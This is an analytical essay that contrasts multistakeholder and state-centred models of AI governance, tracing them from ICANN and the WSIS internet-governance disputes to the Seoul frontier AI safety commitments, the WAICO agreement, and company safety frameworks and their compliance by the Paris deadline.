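# Multistakeholder and State-Centred Models of AI Governance in Chinese and Western Forums

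## What the two models are and how to tell them apart

Governments disagree about who should make international rules for artificial intelligence, and two signings illustrate the disagreement. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed safety promises at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea. The UK government announced that each company would publish how it measures the risks of its most advanced models and, in extreme cases, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes as an independent intergovernmental body.

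No government signed the Seoul promises, and no company signed the Shanghai agreement. The Seoul promises set out how developers should behave. The Shanghai agreement, by the ministry's account, creates an organisation and sets its aims and headquarters; the ministry mentions no duties for developers.

### Who takes part and who decides

Multistakeholder governance is rule-making in which companies, technical experts and civil society (such as campaign groups and charities) take part alongside governments. Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025) defines it as the principle that these groups and academia should work together on digital policy. This definition doesn't specify who makes the final decision. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, argued for a stronger version in a piece for the Internet Governance Project after a lecture tour of Beijing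 in 2018. He wrote that non-state actors should have real authority over matters that need global coordination. The usual example is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. ORF, an Indian think tank, describes ICANN's model as bottom-up and driven by consensus, with governments in an advisory role.

Multilateral governance is rule-making by states, through treaties, votes or consensus among governments. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles "which specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions". Separate deals between pairs of countries would not meet this definition, because each could set different terms.

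Mueller told Chinese officials that no middle ground exists between the multistakeholder and multilateral models, since multilateral governance shuts out everyone except governments. A reader who signed as Richard objected beneath the article that this describes the World Trade Organization, but that UN agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union let companies and other outsiders take part, even though governments make the final decision. Richard seems to be right on the facts. Natorski finds a similar overlap in AI forums, which now include many kinds of participant even though states still control the agenda, the negotiation and the follow-up. The presence of companies therefore does little to show which model a forum follows.

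The state-centred model is the view that governments should make decisions and other actors should contribute under their direction. It is broader than multilateral governance because it also covers a state's relations with its own companies and citizens. Democracies regularly negotiate treaties without holding this view. China has stated a preference for the model, and the argument for it rests on sovereignty. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2015) told an internet conference that each country should choose its own way of regulating cyberspace and take part in international governance as an equal. He complained that existing rules "hardly reflect the desires and interests of the majority of countries".

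That complaint has some merit. A small country can vote at a treaty conference but not in a company's boardroom. The stakeholders are also not chosen by any electorate. Richard's example was copyright, where he thought the industry lobby would grow stronger if the UN's intellectual property agency worked like ICANN. Mueller answers that open processes do not need perfect representation, because they let anyone with knowledge and commitment speak, including people whose own government would not speak for them. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, fears that China's approach would leave companies and civil society "little to no say" over AI standards. Mok is a trustee of the Internet Society, which has long supported the multistakeholder model, so this warning comes from one side of the debate.

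### The Chinese vocabulary

Chinese has separate terms for multilateral and multistakeholder. 多边 (*duōbiān*, "many-sided") is the ordinary word for multilateral, and in diplomacy it refers to relations among states. 多方 (*duōfāng*, "many parties") means only that several parties take part, without specifying which ones or their rank. 多利益攸关方 (*duō lìyì yōuguān fāng*, "many parties with interests at stake") translates multistakeholder in full. ICANN's *全体会议– 多利益相关方在互联网治理生态系统中所扮演的角色* (2021), a transcript of a plenary session, uses a close variant, 多利益相关方.

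Official Chinese texts favour the first two, and Xi's 2015 speech shows how they fit together. The Chinese original, *在第二届世界互联网大会开幕式上的讲话* (Xi, 2015), calls for 多边参与、多方参与 ("multilateral participation, multi-party participation"), placing the two phrases side by side. The official English version, "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", subordinates the second phrase to the first. Xi listed the parties as governments, international organisations, internet companies, technical communities, non-governmental institutions and individual citizens. Any supporter of the multistakeholder model could accept that list, but a few lines later Xi called on "all countries" (各国), rather than all the parties, to study and formulate the rules.

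Mueller reached much the same reading on weaker evidence. China calls its domestic political system one of "multi-party cooperation", in which the Communist Party holds power and eight smaller parties advise. Mueller guessed that "multi-party" internet governance would likewise keep business and civil society in a consultative role. This conclusion fits what Xi said, but the two terms match only in English. In Chinese, the domestic term is 多党, which means several political parties, and the governance term is 多方.

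Xu Peixi, the Beijing professor who organised Mueller's tour, is more generous. In *From ICANN57 Hyderabad to the 3rd WIC Wuzhen Summit* (CircleID, 2016), Xu treated phrases such as "multi-parties" as a constructive compromise that let Chinese hosts signal support for the multistakeholder model, but conceded that the result was "not real multistakeholder".

Neither scholar cites an official explanation for avoiding the longer term. A plausible one is that a stakeholder has a claim to be heard because of its own interests, whatever its government thinks, while a "party" may be there only because a government invited it. That would suit the "community of shared future in cyberspace", a slogan Xi launched in the same speech. In *Community of Shared Future in Cyberspace*, Parete reads the slogan as a case for state-led multilateral governance over multistakeholder approaches.

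Chinese institutions and forums do use the word "multistakeholder", at least in English. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, asked for "greater multilateral and multi stakeholder cooperation" in its submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital policy. An English document from the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, recommends "multilateral and multi-stakeholder exchanges". In both places the word describes cooperation or exchange, and neither phrase gives stakeholders a role in making decisions. Ifri, a French think tank, has warned that many joint statements with China rest on misunderstandings about what shared words mean. The word "multistakeholder" in a communiqué is therefore weak evidence that its signers agree on the model.

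### The forums

Guest lists are not much better as evidence. These are the main places where governments, companies and others meet on the subject:

| Forum | Year | Convener | Type of participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Yearly since 2014 | China | Officials, companies, technical experts |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | G7 governments | Governments; companies that apply its code voluntarily |
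| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 2023 | United Kingdom | Governments, AI companies, academics, civil society |
| AI Seoul Summit | 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | Governments, AI companies, other stakeholders |
| Summit of the Future, New York | 2024 | United Nations | Member states, which adopted the Global Digital Compact |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 2025 | France | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society |
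| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 2026 | India | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society |
| World AI Conference (WAIC) and its high-level governance meeting, Shanghai | Yearly; latest in July 2026 | China | Officials, companies, researchers |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | First held in July 2026 | United Nations | All member states and other participants |
| WAICO, Shanghai | Agreement signed in July 2026 | China | Member governments |

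The last column alone makes the Chinese conferences look about as mixed as the Western ones. *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, along with 1,568 experts. *China champions a safer, fairer global internet* (Azam, 2025) puts attendance at the 2025 Wuzhen gathering at more than 1,600 people from over 130 countries and regions. Neither figure measures how many of those people could change the wording of any text.

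### Four questions

The two models are easier to tell apart by asking who writes the text, who may sign it or vote on it, who checks whether the signers keep to it, and whom the organisers can leave out.

The first question is who drafts the text before it is signed, because the drafters decide what everyone else will argue about. The second is who makes the decisions and who only attends. The third is who checks compliance. This matters most after signing, since a strict rule that nobody checks may change less than a mild one that is checked.

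Both models exclude participants, but of different kinds. EU Cyber Direct's *Multi-stakeholder Governance of Cyberspace* warns that blocking non-state participants from international talks on information technology could set a dangerous precedent. At Western-led summits, governments are more often missing. The leaders at Seoul issued a declaration separate from the company promises, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names the European Union and ten countries behind it. None of the ten is China or a country in Africa or Latin America, although a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did sign the company promises.

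### One rule, made two ways

A simple rule might require developers to test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before releasing it. The rule would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) reports the summit's definition as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Because this definition is relative, a model can be on the frontier one year and well behind it the next, without anyone amending the rule.

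In the first case, companies adopt the rule by pledge. A host government and a group of firms settle on a page or two of wording, and each firm publicly agrees to it. This is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty if broken. Because the wording has to suit every signer, it stays general, and each company fills in the detail through a safety framework, a published document on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI model evaluator METR, compared three such documents. All three provided for tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, set out when to run them, and named conditions for halting development if the safeguards proved too weak.

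The company therefore writes the part of the rule that constrains it. Under the Seoul commitments, it also sets the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, with input from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate", in the UK government's words. The phrase "as appropriate" gives the company considerable discretion over that input.

The company also does most of the checking unless it gives outsiders access. In the three policies that METR compared, the companies stated only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. One news report from the first six months cannot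 establish how companies behaved later, but it does show that outside testers depend on the developer's cooperation. This arrangement leaves out any company that dislikes the rule and declines to sign, as well as the people whom a dangerous model might harm, who have no part in the signing.

Now suppose states adopt the same rule by treaty. Diplomats write the text, and companies and researchers may advise them if the governments allow it. A state that signs is usually not bound until it ratifies. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that acceptance and approval have the same legal effect as ratification, as does accession, the route for states joining a treaty that others have already negotiated. The Shanghai agreement is partway through this process. According to the Xinhua news report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), there were 38 founding members by November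 2026, and China was the first to ratify.

For a testing rule, each state would then need a domestic law that requires its developers to run the tests, and an agency to enforce it. The agency would inspect developers, and an international body, if the treaty creates one, would review the states. A developer cannot opt out once its home government has joined, but if the government opts out, the treaty covers none of the country's developers. A testing treaty without the United States or China would therefore leave out most frontier AI development.

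A treaty is not necessarily stricter than a promise made by companies. Governments that disagree may settle for "appropriate testing" and leave the phrase undefined, while a few companies can promise something exact within weeks. The advantage of a treaty is that someone other than the developer can enforce it. But a treaty takes longer to agree, and the states that matter most may never join.

### "Western" and "Chinese" as tendencies

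According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, China and Russia lead the countries that favour sovereignty in cyberspace, while most liberal democracies favour the multistakeholder model. This familiar division only roughly fits AI. The European Union regulates AI by binding law, the AI Act. Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments, both at Seoul and at home, where 17 of them signed a set in December 2024 under a state-guided industry alliance. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil and Serbia as well as Russia and Cuba among the founding signers of the Shanghai agreement, and these countries probably do not all share China's view of the state.

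The United States fits the Western label least well. Mok observed in August 2025 that the Trump White House, unlike the Biden administration, had not expressed support for the multistakeholder model and had shown little enthusiasm for the UN either. "Western" and "Chinese" therefore describe tendencies in how governments prefer to make rules, and a government can depart from its side's tendency when another method suits it better.

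## How the disagreement began in internet governance

Most of the arguments about who should make rules for AI come from an earlier dispute about the internet. Nearly everyone in that dispute accepted that companies, engineers and civil society should participate in some way, but they disagreed about whether these groups should share in making the decisions.

### ICANN and the American contract

The domain name system translates names such as cnn.com into the numerical addresses of devices on the internet. Each name has to be unique across the world, or the same name could take two users to different places, so somebody has to keep one authoritative list. In the early years a single engineer, Jon Postel, administered the names and numbers. The job later passed to ICANN, a private non-profit corporation formed in California in 1998 under a contract with the US government.

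*Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015), a study of how bodies like ICANN share authority, lists ICANN's main tasks as allocating blocks of addresses to regional registries, setting policy for new domain endings such as .wine, and managing the root zone file, the definitive list of servers for every ending from .com to .uk. Companies, technical bodies, civil society and governments all take part, with different powers. Stakeholder organisations and a nominating committee choose the board, which makes the decisions. Governments sit on an advisory committee, and the board must follow their formal advice or explain its refusal in writing.

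Unlike other governments, the US had more than an advisory role. Until 2016, an agency of the US Commerce Department had to authorise every change to the root zone file, including changes to the entries for other countries' domains. Other governments objected that Washington could in principle hold up a change, and that the arrangement treated states unequally when they were legally equal at the UN. Even supporters of ICANN found it hard to defend. Milton Mueller called American control "a massive deviation from the intended model" in his keynote speech *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (Internet Governance Project, 2024).

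The intended model came from a 1997 Clinton administration policy paper, which rejected government regulation and proposed that a global internet community govern names and numbers through private contracts. Mueller points out that ICANN's founders often spoke of "privatization" and never used "multistakeholder". By his account, the internet community adopted the term between 2002 and 2005 from UN summits that had admitted civil society, because it needed a justification that governments would accept.

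### The World Summit and the Tunis Agenda

The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Many governments arrived believing that sovereign states should make public policy for the internet, rather than ICANN, a Californian corporation. Governments could not settle the matter in Geneva, so the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, set up a working group of 40 people to define internet governance.

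Raymond and DeNardis found that most members of the group that defined multistakeholder governance were senior government officials, many from countries with repressive internet policies. The United States chose not to take part, and nobody represented the main bodies that set standards or ran the addressing system. They conclude that the definition was arguably not the product of a multistakeholder process.

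The UN's Working Group on Internet Governance defined internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, rules and procedures by "governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles". Most of the disagreement is over the phrase "in their respective roles", which can be read as a division of labour or as a ranking, depending on whether the reader thinks the three groups are partners or that states are in charge.

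In Tunis, governments set out each group's role in WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). Under paragraph 35, "policy authority for Internet-related public policy issues is the sovereign right of States". The private sector has an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society has an important role "especially at community level". Governments also took precedence in the drafting. WSIS records show that the subcommittee on internet governance heard statements from stakeholders in nearly every session, but the listed proposals for the disputed final part came from delegations and regional groups.

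In other paragraphs of the WSIS text, by contrast, governments acknowledged that existing arrangements had worked well, "with the private sector taking the lead in day-to-day operations", and endorsed a multi-stakeholder approach at all levels "as far as possible". They also agreed on a process of "enhanced cooperation" to let governments carry out their public policy roles on an equal footing. The process excluded technical and operational matters with no effect on public policy.

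The compromise therefore depends on telling policy from operations, which is often impossible. Adding .amazon to the root zone file is a technical edit, but it also decides whether a company or the countries of the Amazon region have the better claim to the name. An engineer could accurately cite the paragraph on day-to-day operations, and a Brazilian diplomat could just as accurately cite paragraph 35.

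After the Tunis summit, governments that wanted an intergovernmental body for the internet relied on its promise of enhanced cooperation. Supporters of ICANN relied on the summit's definition of internet governance, which at least named the private sector and civil society. Mueller thinks ICANN's supporters deceived themselves. In his view, non-state actors at ICANN were in fact making public policy, and they weakened their claim to do so by welcoming a definition that assigned policy to states.

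ICANN's supporters won on the practical question. JURIST's *Tunis Commitment* (2005), a legal news item on the summit's other declaration, describes the result as effectively leaving ICANN in charge. Governments received a new Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting that could be open to all stakeholders because it would make no decisions. Under the Tunis terms, the forum has no oversight function, its process is non-binding, and it stays out of technical operations.

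### The vote with their pens in Dubai

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, brought governments to Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Companies can join the ITU for an annual fee and help with its technical standards. But as Raymond and DeNardis explain, only member states may change its treaties, and each government decides whether to consult anyone else. All 1,275 proposals at the conference came from member states, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*.

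The members disagreed over whether the treaty should cover the internet. BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* describes a US-led bloc that wanted a hands-off approach and a group including Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East that wanted more government oversight. In *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT*, the American ambassador, Terry Kramer, argued that a clause on spam would make it possible to regulate political speech, since spam is a form of content. He also complained that some governments had tried to bring internet naming and addressing, which ICANN manages, under state control. Inside Global Tech's *New ITU Regulations Face En Masse Rejection* (2012) quotes his broader principle that internet policy "should not be determined by member states".

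Eighty-nine countries signed the treaty in Dubai. The conference chairman counted 55 that did not, according to Khalil (2012). Some of these said they first had to consult at home, so fewer than 55 rejected the treaty outright. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada were among those that refused.

The refusals had a limited legal effect. ITU's *How many countries signed the treaty on the spot in Dubai?* explains that the 1988 treaty still applies to countries that stay out of the new one, and to their dealings with countries that joined. A majority of governments could therefore write a text about the internet but not apply it to the minority, which included the United States, where ICANN was based.

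Kramer's principle was awkward for his own government, which was telling other states to keep out of naming and addressing while one of its agencies approved changes to the root zone file. Edward Snowden made the position worse in June 2013 by revealing the extent of American surveillance over the internet. Mueller says these two episodes forced the government to act. Early in 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand its supervision of ICANN's core functions to a global multistakeholder community.

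### São Paulo and Wuzhen

The announcement came shortly before NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo in April 2014. It was organised by the operator of Brazil's national domain, the chief executive of ICANN and Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. Mueller, who took part, recalls that states had "truly equal status with business and civil society", and regards the meeting as the high point of the multistakeholder movement. Participants discussed mass surveillance, tried to agree on principles for internet governance, and debated how to make ICANN independent and accountable.

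The meeting had no power to bind anyone, so governments gave up little by accepting equal status, but they still argued over the wording. *China's Cyber Diplomacy* (Fang, 2015), an article by a former journalist at a Guangzhou newspaper, reports that China pushed for the word "multilateral" and that the final document left it out.

China held its own conference, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the government of Zhejiang province. Xi Jinping attended for the first time in December 2015. The first principle in his speech was cyber sovereignty, the right of each country to set its own internet rules, which he derived from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. He added that no country should "pursue cyber hegemony", which repeated the old complaint about the US government's contract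 with ICANN without naming either party.

Xi also called for an international system that was "multilateral, democratic and transparent". Governments had used the same three adjectives in the Tunis Agenda, which said that management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic". The same sentence of the Agenda called for "the full involvement" of the private sector and civil society, whereas Xi used the looser phrase "multi-party participation". China could thus present its position as a faithful reading of a text that Western governments had also accepted.

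Fang's description of the guests suggests that attendance was narrower than Xi's list of participants in governance, which had included "non-government institutions". Heads of government, internet executives, academics and engineers attended, but civil society groups did not. On the day of the speech, governments in New York were completing a ten-year review of the World Summit. China and Russia got the word "multilateral" into the review document over Western opposition, which Fang counts as a limited victory. The gain was modest because the word had been in the Tunis text for a decade.

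Fang also argues that a genuine multistakeholder system would have prevented the American surveillance programmes, because companies and campaigners could have monitored and resisted them. This seems too optimistic, because ICANN and the engineers' standards bodies had no authority over any country's intelligence agency, and adding seats at their meetings would not have changed that.

The American contract ended in October 2016, sixteen years after the US government's original deadline and despite opposition from American politicians including Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. This removed the objection that one state had a privilege the others lacked. It did not satisfy governments that wanted states in general to have the final say, because every government, including that of the United States, was now an adviser to a private corporation.

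Western governments have not always been content with that position. In 2024 Mueller complained that the US communications regulator was claiming authority over how networks route traffic, and that the European Union was extending its cybersecurity rules to parts of the domain name system. The regulator and the EU both cited security as their reason.

### The December 2025 review

The UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit reopened the question. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a detailed account by a supporter of the multistakeholder approach, describes two tracks with little contact between them. Stakeholders of every kind commented on drafts from June 2025 onward, in public consultations that few governments attended. Governments then negotiated the final text among themselves from 9 December. The advisory group that the two chairs had created to connect the tracks could not send even a silent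 observer to those negotiations.

The talks nearly failed. The chairs circulated a third revision under a silence procedure, which treats a draft as accepted unless a government objects before the deadline. Governments challenged 55 of its 127 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. According to CircleID, leading American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. The president of the General Assembly produced a final compromise overnight. On 17 December the Assembly adopted it by consensus as resolution 80/173, and the United States recorded its reservations without asking for a vote.

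Companies and campaigners therefore had no seat in the final negotiation, but some of them may have helped to save its result. CircleID gives no evidence that the letter changed the American position. If the letter did change it, the companies influenced the outcome by lobbying their own government, which the state-centred model also allows.

The main institutional decision in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) was to make the IGF a permanent UN forum, with a continuing secretariat in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Its mandate had previously depended on periodic renewal. Governments did not settle how to fund it, but invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable arrangement.

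The longest argument was over the role of governments in the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Some participants, including Russia and several developing countries, wanted a separate governmental track that could negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF saw this as a way to make an open meeting intergovernmental. Under the compromise in paragraph 101, the forum is to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". How the forum organises this dialogue will determine whether other stakeholders can join the discussion or only watch it.

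Governments also reaffirmed the Tunis definition, including "in their respective roles". They described internet governance as "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and, in the same paragraph, kept the reference to enhanced cooperation. Both camps have presented the result as support for their position. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, wrote that the review reaffirms and deepens the multi-stakeholder approach. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, wrote that it advocates "consolidating a multilateral approach to Internet governance". Afnic's reading is closer to the text's wording on internet governance, though the RCC can point to the renewed commitment to Tunis and to a paragraph on the sovereign equality of states.

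CircleID supports the first reading by counting references to stakeholders or the multistakeholder approach. The Tunis Agenda contained 22, the 2015 review 19, and the new resolution 51. The count measures how comfortable governments have become with the word, but those governments excluded every other stakeholder from the room where they agreed to use it.

### What scholars make of multistakeholderism

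Mueller makes the most direct case for governance by non-state actors. The internet works because everyone uses compatible names, addresses and protocols, and he argues that separate rules from 193 states would fragment it. He prefers a transnational community with direct authority over one defined problem. His argument is deliberately narrow, and he does not think ICANN could handle social media content or liability for AI. He expects that trying to do so would damage the work it already does.

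Raymond and DeNardis are more interested in finding out where the multistakeholder model exists than in defending it. They count an arrangement as multistakeholder only if at least two kinds of actor take part and share authority. ICANN, which gives different groups different powers, qualifies. So does the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core technical standards, takes no formal votes and lets anyone join. The ITU does not qualify, because companies may attend but only states make the important rules.

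They then divided internet governance into 43 tasks and asked who performs each one. Private companies carry out many of them alone. For example, network operators sign contracts with each other to connect their networks, and social media companies set the privacy terms that users must accept. They conclude that a number of crucial functions are "perhaps closer to industry self-regulation" than to genuine multistakeholder governance.

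This finding limits the familiar objection that corporations capture multistakeholder bodies, because much of the internet had no shared body to capture. Raymond and DeNardis add, however, that companies can use the multistakeholder label to keep out newcomers or protect a market advantage, and that governments can use it to gain power over areas where they had none.

Mueller replies that governments make poor guardians against corporate power. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Interview with Milton Mueller, part III*, he says that once governments took an interest in ICANN, they asked for special rights to country names in new domains and unrestricted police access to data about domain owners, but not for consumer rights or civil liberties. His examples are a good reason to doubt that governments represent the public in such forums, though they give no reason to trust companies more.

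A second objection is that multistakeholder bodies are undemocratic because nobody elects their participants. Critics add that the public has come to accept these bodies as a normal way to govern without anyone properly examining their democratic legitimacy. They also contrast these bodies with government or UN consultations, where officials listen to outsiders but remain responsible for the decision. On this view, a parliament can at least punish a minister for a bad treaty, while users have no comparable way to hold anyone accountable for a bad domain name policy.

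Mueller answers that an open process lets individuals speak for themselves, but he concedes that few people have the time, money and knowledge to follow every controversy. Raymond and DeNardis found the same problem at the IETF, where anyone may take part but effective participation requires technical expertise, fluent English, travel funds and familiarity with the group's customs.

Those requirements also favour rich countries. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that during the 2025 review, members of the G77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, complained that governments and industry in the Global North increasingly shape decisions affecting them. Raymond and DeNardis suggest that such countries often prefer the ITU because many gained independence recently and value sovereignty highly, have few specialists to send to new bodies, and know how to work in old ones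 that give each state an equal vote. Countries can prefer the ITU without sympathising with Chinese internet policy.

One reply to the complaint about who shapes decisions is to hold meetings closer to people who cannot travel. According to the UN General Assembly, more than 170 national, regional and youth versions of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) now exist. They give many more people a chance to speak, but because the IGF makes no binding decisions, they do little to answer the complaint.

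Some of the debate is about whether to keep the word "multistakeholder". *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* argues that the label is too crude and that processes that are not very open have adopted it. The paper proposes four criteria instead. Mueller would drop the word altogether. He says that any organisation can invite a crowd and call itself multistakeholder, and that the label obscures who decides. CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents*, a reply to such criticism, grants that the questions about accountability and legitimacy are real but treats multistakeholderism as something that exists and can be judged good or bad.

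The sharper disagreement is over whether the two models can be combined. CircleID's account of the 2025 review calls them "two sides of one coin", with negotiations between governments embedded in a wider multistakeholder setting. Mueller regards them as rivals for the same authority. The history supports Mueller's view in cases that require a binding decision, such as the dispute over the root zone file. It supports CircleID's view in settings such as the IGF, where no binding decisions are made.

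### What carried over to AI

The vocabulary of internet governance carried over easily to AI. CircleID argues that the Tunis definition is broad enough to cover AI, so there is "no need to reinvent the wheel". But the definition includes the phrase "in their respective roles", and applying it to AI extends a twenty-year disagreement over what that phrase means. In resolution 80/173, governments welcomed a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", which again doesn't specify how authority is divided among them.

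The technical reason for cooperating on internet governance did not apply to AI. A company that sells domain names needs everyone else to recognise the same root zone file, because names that work for only some users are worth little. It therefore has a commercial interest in following the common rules even when it dislikes them. An AI developer has no such need, because its model will run whether or not other developers or international bodies approve of how the developer tested it.

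In his 2024 Internet Governance Project keynote, Mueller drew a pessimistic conclusion from this. AI has "no centralized root zone", he said, and so nothing that would give the actors an interest in a common institution. He found it "truly laughable" to imagine them all agreeing on one, given how far their interests diverge and how closely AI is tied to national security. His prediction has held up so far. Two years later, several international bodies and meetings deal with AI, but they have different members, and there is none that all the main developers and governments accept as the place to make rules.

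States also have a stronger position on AI than they had on the internet. Mueller observes that domain names were a new resource over which only the American government had authority, and this allowed a private body to establish itself. The few firms that build the most capable AI models have offices, staff and data centres in countries whose governments can already regulate them. This concentration in a few firms also weakens the claim of an independent technical community. The engineers who wrote internet standards worked for many organisations and published their specifications for anyone to use, whereas much of the expertise on frontier AI belongs to employees of the companies that the rules would govern.

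The Chinese side has applied its position on internet governance to AI with few changes. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, where Xi had set out cyber sovereignty ten years earlier, proposed a framework for frontier AI centred on the United Nations. A UN framework would give every government a seat, which ICANN's critics had long wanted for the internet. But it would have no equivalent of the root zone file to make developers follow it, so it would depend on their home governments for enforcement, as any treaty does.

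## Company safety pledges made at Western-led summits

Governments can ask AI developers in several countries directly to follow the same rules, without waiting for every other government to agree. The United Kingdom and South Korea did this with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also called the Seoul commitments, which they announced with the first 16 signers on 21 May 2024. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called it "a world first" for so many leading AI companies from different parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments, Computer Weekly reported.

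### The signers

Nine of the 16 companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai) from China.

The host governments published the list of signers and could add to it without renegotiating the text. On 7 February 2025, days before the next summit began in Paris, officials added new companies to the UK government's web page for the pledges, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia and Magic, which are American, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which are Chinese. This brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese.

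The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, had pointed out a few weeks earlier that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The others probably did not object to the content of the promises, because 17 Chinese companies signed a similar set with a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists Zhipu and 01.AI among the 17, so both companies made both sets of promises. Most of the 17 did not make such promises to the two foreign governments.

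### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which is about two pages long and has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

Under the first outcome, companies manage the risks of their frontier models. This involves several steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
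2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

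The second outcome is accountability, which here is internal to each company. Each signer assigns responsibilities and resources for keeping the promises and reviews its own arrangements for doing so.

The third outcome is transparency towards outsiders. Companies promise to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They promise to share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". They also promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public help to assess the risks, which a company could do by stating that none of them are involved.

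The only new duty with a deadline required each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the February 2025 summit in France. The text allows the companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly.

The non-profit METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind appeared that September. The hosts of the Seoul summit in effect asked 16 companies to adopt a practice that a few companies had already started.

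OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quoted in December 2025, turns the Seoul promises into a procedure. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI said it would not release such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI required safeguards for such a model during development too, even if it had no plans to release it.

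Each step in this procedure depends on OpenAI's own judgement. Its staff decide how to test the model, whether the result counts as "meaningful" help and when a risk is "sufficiently" reduced. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the analysis, but the company's leaders can overrule the group.

### Compliance by the Paris deadline

Twelve of the 20 signers had published a framework by early 2025, according to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese companies had published nothing comparable.

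The deadline seems to have had some effect. METR's first comparison of these documents, in August 2024, covered only three. Several large companies published theirs in the weeks before the Paris summit. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Wildeford praised the new commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI and asked where Mistral's was. METR's list in December 2025 still contained the same twelve companies, so none of those that missed the deadline had published a document in the ten months since.

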